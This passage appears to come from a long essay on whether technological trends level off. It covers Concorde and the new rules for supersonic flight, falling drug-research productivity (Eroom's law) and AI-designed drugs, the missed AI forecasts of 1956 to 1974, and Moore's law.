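Airlines were the other possible customers for faster aircraft. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about 900 km/h, as the Boeing 787 does today. That is about 85% of the speed of sound at cruising height, just below the speed at which drag rises steeply.

Britain and France tried to go beyond it. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* says that they agreed to build Concorde in 1962, and that President Kennedy committed the United States to a larger and faster rival the following year. Concorde entered service in 1976, the year of the SR-71's record, and cruised at Mach 2.02. Its aluminium skin could not have withstood a much higher speed, since the formula above gives about 120 °C at Mach 2.02. Concorde flew from New York to London in just under three and a half hours, half the time the journey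 takes now.

But Concorde carried only about 100 passengers. At cruising speed its lift was about seven times its drag, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747, and it burned roughly four times as much fuel per seat. Airlines had taken out options on more than seventy, but most gave them up in the early 1970s, and the oil crisis then made fuel far more expensive. Only the British and French national airlines bought any. The two governments never recovered the development cost of more than £1 billion. Some passengers were willing to pay high fares to save three hours, but too few to support more than a handful of aircraft. The last Concordes retired in 2003, three years after a crash near Paris that killed 113 people.

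Noise also kept the market small. An aircraft flying faster than sound produces shock waves that merge on the way down and reach the ground as a loud double crack, the sonic boom. In 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which campaigned against the American airliner. Congress stopped funding the project in 1971, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the United States. Concorde could fly at full speed only over the sea, which ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles.

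### The new rules and the new aircraft

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to lift the ban. The deadline was 3 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), but the agency did not publish a proposal until July 2026. The proposed rule, FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), would replace the speed limit with a noise limit. Aircraft could fly supersonically over land if the pressure of the boom at the surface stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 pounds per square foot for Concorde.

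Pilots can meet this limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, so the shock waves bend upwards as they descend. In still air, they turn back before reaching the ground if the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level, about 1,225 km/h, which is Mach 1.15 at cruising height. The proposal would therefore let airliners fly over land about a third faster than they do now, but still much slower than Concorde.

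The FAA calls the proposal a first step. It still has to set noise limits for take-off and landing, and it does not expect anyone to apply for certification of a supersonic aircraft under this rule alone. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency, does not expect to finish its own standard for quieter booms before 2031. In March 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to allow flights whose boom never reaches the ground, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). The Senate had not voted on it by the end of June.

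NASA is testing a different approach with the X-59, whose long nose and unusual shape are meant to keep the shock waves from merging. It first flew supersonically in June 2026 and had reached Mach 1.53 by late October, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026). NASA plans to measure the noise, then fly the aircraft over selected communities and ask people what they think of the sound.

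The most advanced supersonic airliner project is Overture, from the American company Boom Supersonic. It is meant to carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7, so even if it succeeds it will be slower than Concorde. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core, but AI gets the first ride* (2026) reports that Boom decided to build its own engine after Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and three other large engine makers were not interested. Boom first ran the engine's core on 21 November 2026. The core will be used first in generators for data centres, and Boom hopes that these sales will pay for the airliner. The launch customer for the generators, which had ordered $1.25 billion worth, pulled out in September. Boom has also conceded that Overture may miss its 2029 target by a year or two.

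### Faster vehicles and better airliners

Whether speed records stopped in 1976 depends on what counts as an aircraft. In 1967 William Knight flew the X-15 at 7,274 km/h, about twice the record the SR-71 set in 1976. The X-15 did not qualify for the main record because it had a rocket engine and launched from under a bomber's wing. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 10,870 km/h on a scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic while the fuel burns, but the engine ran for only about ten seconds.

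The crew of the Apollo 10 spacecraft came back from the Moon in 1969 at about 39,900 km/h, a speed the aircraft curve would not have reached until around 2014. No crew has gone much faster since, so the top speed including spacecraft has levelled off too.

Aviation kept improving in other ways after 1976. The record for the longest flight without refuelling rose from 20,169 km in 1962 to 40,212 km in 1986, when Dick Rutan and Jeana Yeager flew around the world. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate that a passenger's risk of dying fell from about one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. That risk halved about every nine years, slightly faster than speed had doubled before 1976.

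The average US fare per kilometre has also roughly halved since the late 1970s, after adjusting for inflation. New airliners in 2019 burned about 40% less fuel for the same work than those of 1970, partly because engine makers added large fans that push a lot of air backwards slowly. Moving twice as much air at half the added speed gives the same thrust and leaves half as much energy in the exhaust. Such fans are poorly suited to supersonic flight because their width causes too much drag. Engine makers were still finding improvements, but their customers now wanted cheaper flights more than faster ones.

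## New medicines: more spending for each new drug

Unlike builders of fast aircraft, who ran out of customers in the 1970s, drug companies still had customers and kept increasing their research spending. Yet for most of the second half of the twentieth century, they produced about the same number of new drugs each year. In antibiotics, new discoveries nearly stopped.

### Antibiotics from the soil

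Most classes of antibiotic in use today date from about 1940 to the early 1960s. Penicillin, which comes from a mould, became a medicine in the early 1940s. By then Selman Waksman, a soil microbiologist at Rutgers University, was systematically searching for other antibiotics. He had noticed that actinomycetes, a group of soil bacteria, stop other bacteria from growing near them.

His method was simple and cheap. A researcher spread diluted soil on a plate of agar, a nutrient jelly, waited for colonies to grow, and then poured on a second layer of agar containing the bacterium to be killed. A clear ring appeared around any colony that released an antibiotic. According to *High-Throughput Screening of Biodiversity for Antibiotic Discovery*, researchers then grew the promising strains in liquid and diluted it repeatedly to find the lowest concentration that still worked.

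Waksman's screening covered well over 10,000 strains from 1939, according to *Antibiotic Discovery*. The early finds were too toxic for patients, but in 1943 his student Albert Schatz isolated streptomycin, the first antibiotic that worked against tuberculosis. American drug companies set up their own large screening programmes. A table in *The Diverse Search for Synthetic, Semisynthetic and Natural Product Antibiotics* dates the discovery of three more major classes of antibiotic (the cephalosporins, chloramphenicols and tetracyclines) to 1945.

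The method worked for about twenty years, then mostly turned up known compounds. A clear ring shows that a colony makes something that stops bacteria, but not what the substance is. If one soil strain in 100 makes a common antibiotic and one in 100,000 makes a rare one, a laboratory that tests 100,000 strains will find the rare antibiotic about once and the common one about 1,000 times. Chemists must do some work to recognise each find. In the early 1940s even the common antibiotics were new, so nearly every find was worth identifying.

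There may still have been antibiotics left to find in nature, because the plates could reveal only bacteria that grow quickly on agar and constantly release large amounts of antibiotic. According to *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development*, about 99% of the bacteria in soil and seawater do not grow under normal laboratory conditions. In 2015 researchers announced teixobactin, an antibiotic they had found by growing such bacteria in chambers buried in soil.

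In the 1960s and 1970s companies turned to altering existing antibiotics. Chemists made successive generations of penicillins and cephalosporins that were more effective or easier to take, but this work produced no new classes. Meanwhile, resistance spread, because an antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply, and bacteria can also pass resistance genes to each other. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin had already risen from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. Researchers therefore needed new antibiotics just to keep treating the same infections.

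Companies have little reason to supply new antibiotics, because doctors hold them in reserve to slow resistance, which keeps sales low. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in 2019.

### Approvals per billion dollars

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues examined drugs of every kind in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. Their main finding was that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* quotes the finding.

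Sixty years contain 6.7 periods of nine years, and

2^(60/9) ≈ 100

so the halving rule implies a hundredfold fall by 2010. The paper itself gives a fall of about 80-fold, which corresponds to a halving every nine and a half years. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, a later essay for the OECD, rounds the figure to a hundredfold.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until around 2010, so the decline in new drugs per dollar came entirely from rising spending. If approvals were the same at the start and end of the period, spending rose 80-fold to 100-fold, or nearly 8% a year for sixty years. Profits funded this spending but grew more slowly. In the early 1960s the industry earned about twice what it spent on research, and it now spends more on research than it earns.

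The measure is crude because it counts a COVID-19 vaccine and a marginal cancer drug as one approval each. It also overstates productivity in the 1950s, when companies did not have to prove that a drug worked. The FDA later reviewed 3,443 products from before 1962 and found 1,051 of them ineffective. If the same share of the new drugs of 1950 were ineffective, the fall would still be about seventyfold instead of a hundredfold.

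### Four proposed causes

Scannell and his colleagues called their first explanation the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if the Beatles' records were free, listeners never tired of them, and every new song had to be better. Drug companies are in that position, because a drug whose patent has expired works as well as ever and often costs about a tenth as much as a new one. In 1994 about a third of American prescriptions were for generic copies of such drugs, and now more than 90% are. Companies therefore avoid diseases that have good old drugs and work on those for which decades of research have produced no good treatment, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease.

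Regulators have also become less willing to accept risk. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, and in 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The 2012 paper describes a ratchet in which each disaster leads to stricter rules that regulators rarely loosen. Patients benefit from much of this caution, but the number of approvals per dollar doesn't measure that benefit.

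The third cause the paper gives is a tendency to throw money at research. While profits were high, companies hired more people and started more projects to beat their rivals to market, and some of this spending produced little.

The last cause is too much faith in molecular biology and mass testing. In the 1950s, researchers often gave a compound to animals, or even to patients, and watched what happened. Researchers now tend to choose a protein that seems to cause a disease and test huge numbers of compounds against it. This is much faster, but it depends on choosing the right protein.

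The paper did not calculate how much each cause contributed. In his OECD essay, Scannell gives most weight to competition from generics and the poor quality of laboratory tests, which he thinks are linked. The Beatles comparison fits antibiotics imperfectly because resistance makes the old ones less effective, but cheap old antibiotics still cure most infections.

### Faster tools without faster results

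Laboratory equipment improved over the same period, so it doesn't explain the decline. The 2012 paper lists how much several tools improved, and the last row of the table shows the decline for comparison.

| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-like molecules one chemist can make in a year | about 800 times more | 1980s and 1990s |
| Speed of DNA sequencing | over a billion times faster | since the 1970s |
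| Labour needed to work out a protein's shape with X-rays | at least 1,000 times less | since the 1960s |
| Cost of testing a collection of compounds on a protein | 10 times less | since the mid-1990s |
| New drugs per billion dollars of research | about 80 times fewer | 1950 to 2010 |

A forecaster who extrapolated any of the first four trends to new drugs would have expected the number of drugs per dollar to rise, but it fell. Scannell argues that the tools sped up steps that were not holding drug research back. The hard step is predicting which compounds will help patients, and testing more compounds does not improve that prediction.

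Suppose that 10 compounds in a collection of 10,000 would work in patients. A laboratory test passes 9 of them, but it also passes 1% of the useless ones, or about 100. Of the 109 compounds that go on to human trials, 9 succeed, or 8%. If robots let a company test 100,000 compounds, 1,089 go on to trials and 90 succeed, which is still 8%. Trials account for most of the cost, so the cost per successful drug barely changes. But if a better test passed only 0.1% of the useless compounds, the original collection would yield the same 9 drugs from 19 trials instead of 109.

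Scannell calls this a test's predictive validity, meaning how well its ranking of compounds matches the ranking that trials in patients would give. In 2016 he and Jim Bosley calculated that changing the correlation between a laboratory test and results in patients by 0.1 can matter as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds.

This also suggests why productivity kept falling. Where animal tests predicted well, as for bacterial infections and high blood pressure, researchers found good drugs. These became cheap generics, which made further work on those diseases unprofitable. The tests that predicted poorly stayed in use because they had not led to drugs good enough to make them redundant. Companies have little incentive to develop better tests because, although they can patent a molecule, rivals can copy what a company learns about a disease from a better test.

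The success rate of human trials fits this account. Regulators approve only about 12% of the drug candidates that companies test in people, and KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* (2026) reports that this rate has changed little in decades. The industry spends about $140 billion a year on these trials.

### The partial recovery since 2010

The decline in approvals per dollar stopped around 2010. The FDA approved 21 new drugs that year and 50 in 2024. Spending also rose, so approvals per dollar grew more slowly than approvals. Even a doubling would have left approvals per dollar at about a fiftieth of their 1950 level.

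Scannell attributes much of the recovery to genetics. When a fault in a single gene causes a disease, researchers can identify the patients who have it and build a laboratory test that reproduces the fault. Such tests are good at predicting whether a drug will work in patients. But most of these diseases are rare, so the average new drug now has fewer eligible patients. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases, in which single genes play a smaller part. The recovery is therefore stronger when measured by the number of new drugs than by the number of patients they can help.

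### Drugs found with AI

AI is the newest of the fast tools, and several companies have built their research around it. Their drugs have to pass the usual three phases of trials. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in hundreds or thousands of patients.

The most widely cited count of how AI-discovered drugs perform in clinical trials is a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* reports their finding that 21 of 24 such drugs succeeded in Phase I, well above the industry's usual rate. Only 4 of 10 succeeded in Phase II, which is about normal. Ten drugs are too few to estimate the Phase II rate precisely, since four successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

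Scannell's argument would predict this pattern. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that Phase I mainly tests the molecule, which AI seems to design well, whereas Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen protein helps patients. In 2026, the chemist and Nobel laureate Michael Levitt likewise said that researchers have good computer models of atoms and proteins, but "we don't have good computer models for patients".

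More recent figures are somewhat better. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of drugs from AI-based companies advance from Phase II, compared with 29% across the industry. If that held and nothing else changed, about 50% more drugs would reach the market from the same number of Phase II trials. But the data are limited, and choosing easier diseases would also raise a company's success rate. In *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), Ren Feng, co-chief executive of the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, told City News Service that AI drugs had not yet shown a higher success rate, mainly because too few had finished late-stage trials.

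Insilico's leading drug, rentosertib, treats a disease that scars the lungs. The company says that AI identified the protein to target and designed the molecule. According to Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, getting from the protein to a drug candidate took 18 months instead of the usual three or four years. In a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 ml more air after 12 weeks than at the start, and those on placebo 20 ml less. The results and margins of error in AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* imply a difference of 119 ml between the two groups, with a 95% range from about -11 to 248 ml, so chance could still explain it. A Phase III trial with 320 patients began in 2026 and should run until the end of 2029.

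The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion. In two Phase III trials, 61% and 52% of patients taking it had at least a 90% improvement after 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). Zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, a rival pill, in a direct comparison. The FDA is due to decide on approval in the first quarter of 2027.

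People dispute how much credit AI deserves for zasocitinib. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* notes that Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Zasocitinib acts on the same protein as Sotyktu, which was already on sale, so it is good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can find new ways to treat a disease.

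Other candidates have failed. DSP-1181 entered human trials in 2020 and is often described as the first AI-designed drug to do so. Its developers dropped it two years later. A Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). A conference study cited in IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) counted 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials, and only 8 of them had completed Phase II. As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug.

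Some companies now apply AI to the trials themselves. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, simulates trials on virtual patients and gave Reuters its predictions for several real trials before the results came out. Five of the first six were correct. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so the record is encouraging but short. If such predictions prove reliable, they would address the step that Scannell considers the bottleneck.

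AI has a better chance of speeding up the discovery of antibiotics, because tests on bacteria and infected animals predict well what will happen in patients. In August 2025 a team led by James Collins at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that AI models had generated more than 36 million possible compounds. The team made 24 of them, and seven worked against bacteria. Two of the seven reduced infections in mice, one against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and the other against MRSA, a staphylococcus that resists most penicillins. But a company that brought either compound to market would face the same low sales that Achaogen did.

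## Artificial intelligence from 1956 to 1974: early programs and missed forecasts

The field of artificial intelligence took its name from a summer workshop that John McCarthy and three colleagues organised at Dartmouth College in 1956. Early progress was fast. Within about ten years, several of the field's founders had predicted machines that would match people at almost any mental task, and some had given dates.

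### The early programs

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed an audience in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English, such as "TNT is produced from coal". The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). In the press release (IBM, 1954), the Georgetown linguist Leon Dostert predicted that computers might be translating in important fields "five, perhaps three years hence". He told a reporter (Ubell, 1954) that the work was at its "Kitty Hawk" stage, referring to the place where the Wright brothers first flew.

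By 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems. They tried it on *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had set out to derive mathematics from logic, and it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter. One of these says that a statement which implies its own negation is false. The program worked backwards from the theorem and looked for an axiom of similar form. It found "if p or p, then p" and put "not p" in place of p:

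if (not p or not p), then not p

The book defines "p implies q" as "not p or q", so the part in brackets means "p implies not p", which completes the proof. When no axiom fitted, the program looked for an intermediate statement that would lead to the theorem and tried to prove that first. The three men then wrote the General Problem Solver, which worked on puzzles in a similar way, by comparing its position with the goal and setting smaller goals in between.

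Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned from experience. It scored a position by adding up features, such as the number of pieces on each side, each multiplied by a weight. It then looked several moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and adjusted the weights if its original score had been wrong. In 1959 Samuel reported that after eight to ten hours of play the program was better than he was. In 1962 it won a game against a strong player, which the press took as a victory over a master. In 1966 it lost all eight of its games against two of the world's best players.

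Around 1970 Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the most impressive program of the period, which could discuss a simulated table of coloured blocks in ordinary English. If he told it to pick up a red block with a green one on top, it worked out that it had to move the green one first. If an instruction was ambiguous, it asked what he meant.

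### The forecasts and when they came true

Simon gave the best-known forecasts on 14 November 1957, at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh. The talk, which he had prepared with Newell, appeared the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create", and made four predictions for the next ten years.

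Simon later wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this prediction to his 1965 book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960 in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

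| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers translate in important fields | Dostert, 1954 | 1957 to 1959 | Rough translations from the 1970s, good ones from the 2010s |
| A computer is world chess champion | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s |
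| Critics find real beauty in a computer's music | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | Disputed, though in the 1990s listeners mistook a program's work for Bach's |
| Most theories in psychology are computer programs or statements about them | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | Not in this form, though many psychologists adopted computer models |
| Machines can do any work a man can do | Simon, 1960 or 1965 | 1980 or 1985 | Still untrue, above all of manual work |
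| Few compartments of intellect remain beyond machines | Minsky, 1967 | 1990s | Arguably the 2020s |

Minsky's 1961 forecast had no fixed date. He was 33 when he made it, and when he died in 2016, no machine had surpassed people in general intelligence.

The mathematician I.J. Good made several forecasts about machine intelligence, and his expectations shifted over time. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected machines that could design better machines to arrive in 1978. In 1970 he expected a machine more intelligent than any person around 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970, his expected date moved 16 years later.

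### Search and the combinatorial explosion

The Logic Theorist and the game-playing programs searched through possible steps for a sequence that led to the goal. This works well on small problems, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. A typical chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so a program that looks n half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player) must consider

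positions = 35ⁿ

Four half-moves lead to 1.5 million positions, and eight lead to more than 2 trillion. Because each extra half-move multiplies the work by 35, faster computers help little. If their speed doubles every two years, after ten years they are 32 times faster, which is not quite enough to search one more half-move. A computer a thousand times faster can search fewer than two more half-moves ahead.

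Programmers reduced the work with rules of thumb, which they called heuristics, and with a shortcut that doesn't change the result of the search. Once a program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. At best, this cuts the 2 trillion positions to about 3 million, so a program can look roughly twice as far ahead in the same time. Without any shortcut, Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, would have needed three hours to look eight half-moves ahead. But even with the shortcut, the number of positions grows exponentially as a program looks further ahead.

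The applied mathematician James Lighthill thought researchers had not recognised what this "combinatorial explosion" implied. In his review of Lighthill's report, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy answered that they had known about it from the beginning and that heuristics existed to reduce it. However, he conceded that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics. In effect, both agreed that the available methods could not contain the explosion.

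McCarthy also bet £250 that a program would play chess well above amateur level by 1978. The Scottish master David Levy took the bet, and McCarthy lost when Levy beat the best program in a short match that year.

### Translation without general knowledge

Early success also misled people because the first programs worked in tiny worlds, where they needed almost no general knowledge. The Georgetown team knew in advance which sentences its program would have to translate. Winograd's program only had to handle blocks and the table, so it could resolve most ambiguities by logic.

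General text is different because many of its words have more than one meaning. In the 1960s a US Air Force system translating a Russian article on space biology rendered "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", because Russian uses one word for both cell and cage and another for both tissue and fabric. In a list with wheat and peas, the system translated the Russian word for onion as "onion/bow", because it had no information about which of the two is a crop. The number of possible readings also multiplies with each ambiguous word, so a sentence containing ten words with two meanings each has 1,024 possible readings.

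Both examples come from the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC, 1966). American government agencies set up the committee in 1964, with John Pierce of Bell Laboratories as chairman. It concluded that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect". It printed recent machine translations beside the older Georgetown sentences and pointed out that the Georgetown sentences were easier to read. It called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

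ALPAC also cited tests in which readers of unedited machine translations in physics were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Correcting the output by hand helped, but when the Georgetown project tried this in 1962, it took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more. The government also had no shortage of translators. One federal agency had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Machine translation therefore lacked customers, as supersonic airliners did a few years later.

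Hutchins thinks the comparison with the 1954 Georgetown demonstration was unfair. In *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), he points out that two of the four later systems were still experimental and that they were translating text nobody had prepared them for, whereas the Georgetown system was built for the sentences it translated. This is a fair defence of the later systems, but it also explains why the demonstration was a poor basis for a forecast. Hutchins also faults the committee for considering only the American government's need for Russian translations and ignoring what businesses might want.

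The report put government spending on machine translation and related work at $20 million over ten years, though Hutchins estimates that translation research itself received closer to $12 million to $13 million. Substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years. Hutchins adds that the report was not the only cause, because several projects had ended before it appeared. Georgetown's project had received no funding since 1963, and one at the University of Texas continued until 1975.

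### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded most university research in AI, asked Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, finished *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972) that July, and published it the following year. He found that most people in the field were disappointed with what they had achieved in 25 years. Chess programs played at the level of a good county club player, and their skill came mainly from human knowledge that programmers had built into the scoring of positions. Programs that contained a lot of detailed knowledge about one narrow subject did well, while programs meant to be general did badly.

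Some researchers told Lighthill that Winograd's program had restored their optimism. He admired it, but noted that a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about a table of blocks. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the same methods from working in a much wider world. Winograd's approach did not lead to programs that could discuss the world in general.

Lighthill reported the common view that no general system would learn from a large body of knowledge before the end of the century, which turned out to be about right. But he wrote that machine recognition of handwriting seemed "completely out of reach", and by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read the amounts on cheques. He thought this limit was nearer than it was, as Price had in 1963 when he thought science was already levelling off.

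The British government used the report to justify ending AI support at all but two universities, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency also cut its AI funding around 1973. But historians disagree about how bad the following years were. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson thought the promise of applications kept overall funding up, and he called the decade from 1975 a boom. In the 1980s, Britain restored the money it had cut.

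Such cuts can make a pessimistic forecast come true, because research slows down without money. But they do not explain why the forecasts of 1957 failed. Those were all due by 1967, before the Lighthill report and, in most of AI, before any cuts.

### How widespread the optimism was

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and tracked down the original sources of many forecasts. He concludes that AI hype peaked from 1956 to 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it in retelling. The worst example is a 1970 Life magazine article that quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this. The journalist also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could travel about the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

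Minsky later said that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anything from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977, so hindsight may have coloured Minsky's memory. Minsky's bold forecast of 1967, by contrast, is in his own book.

After his claim about "any work", Simon went on to say that people would keep their advantage in some manual jobs, some kinds of problem solving and work that involves dealing with others face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant machines with fully human intelligence. But Simon was making an economic argument about comparative advantage, under which people keep the jobs where machines beat them by the least. People could keep those jobs even if machines could do everything, so the context softens the forecast only a little.

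Other experts expected much slower progress. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% thought machines would reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In 1961 McCarthy tried and failed to persuade Pierce, the future chairman of ALPAC, to be more optimistic. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the programs' methods were too unlike human thinking to lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser finds Dreyfus's criticism largely correct and impressive in hindsight.

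Most AI papers of the time made no forecast. Optimists probably had more reason than doubters to publish predicted dates, so the surviving forecasts are likely to be more optimistic than the average researcher was.

### What the forecasters were extrapolating

Simon said he based his predictions partly on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". In the same talk, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he warned that successful programs were "still very few". He was forecasting ten years ahead when the Logic Theorist was less than two years old. Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors, devised for technology costs, gives no finite answer for a record of three years or less.

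Researchers also had no common measure of progress. Nobody could say whether proving 38 theorems was a bigger step than winning a game of checkers, or how many such steps remained. Minsky came closest to stating a rate. In 1961 he said that one model of computer was solving problems ten times harder than it had two or three years earlier, but he gave no unit of difficulty. Today's forecasters can at least plot several years of scores on the same tests.

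The forecasters relied more on a theory than on a trend. They believed they had found the general principles of intelligence and only had to apply them more widely. Many thought that anyone who understood great chess would understand the core of human thinking. McCarthy says the General Problem Solver and a later scheme led their inventors to publish forecasts with dates, and that machines might have met those dates if the schemes had been as general as the inventors believed. Hawking made a similar mistake in 1980, when he expected supergravity to complete physics. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (*Allen Newell*, 1997), Newell spent more and more of his later career on the limitations of these early programs.

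### Decades late and by other methods

Much of what the early forecasters predicted eventually happened. Computer chess came closest to developing as they expected. Deep Blue searched ahead and scored positions as the early programs had, though it relied far more on speed. In 2017 the program AlphaZero reached a higher level by playing against itself and learning from the results, an idea that goes back to Samuel.

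Programs got better at translating, recognising speech and identifying objects in pictures mainly after researchers stopped trying to write down the rules and let the programs learn from many examples. Good machine translation came from neural networks, which learn by changing the connections between many simple units. Shannon had suggested something similar in 1961, when he thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new kind of computer in which no single component has a describable job. But he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells within the next decade or two.

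In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published a book that proved how little the simplest neural networks can do, and funding for such networks soon fell to almost nothing. When the twenty years in Simon's forecast ended, few researchers were working on neural networks, which later brought machines much closer to what he had predicted.

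## Trends that continued when experts expected them to level off

Fields where progress slowed, such as fundamental physics, aircraft speed and drug research, can suggest causes, but they can't show how often trends slow, because they were chosen for having slowed. Forecasters have also predicted the end of trends that then continued for decades. Well-known examples are transistor counts, solar power and falling birth rates. These examples are a biased sample too, because people remember them for the experts' errors. Estimating how often trends continue requires tests on many technologies at once.

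### Transistor counts and clock speeds

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. The last column of the table shows the result of doubling at that rate, starting from Intel's first microprocessor.

| Year | Chip | Transistors | Doubling every two years |
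|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| 1978 | Intel 8086 | 29,000 | 26,000 |
| 1989 | Intel 486 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| 2006 | Intel Core 2 Duo | 291 million | 430 million |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100 | 80 billion | 110 billion |
| 2024 | Nvidia Blackwell | 208 billion | 220 billion |

Nvidia made Blackwell by joining two chips, because manufacturers cannot print a single chip much larger than the H100. If we count only one of them, the trend was about two years behind schedule after 53 years. Chips have also grown, from 12 square millimetres for the 4004 to 814 for the H100, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years.

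Engineers predicted the end of Moore's law so often that Peter Lee of Microsoft joked that the number of people doing so doubled every two years. In 2013 Robert Colwell, a former chief architect at Intel, chose 2020 as the earliest date for its end and said he could be talked into 2022. In 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared it over, but he was talking mainly about cost. In the 38-year price record that Farmer and Lafond used, transistors became about 39% cheaper each year, but by several industry estimates their price has hardly fallen since the early 2010s. Those estimates support Huang's claim about cost, but the number of transistors on Nvidia's chips stayed close to the old trend.

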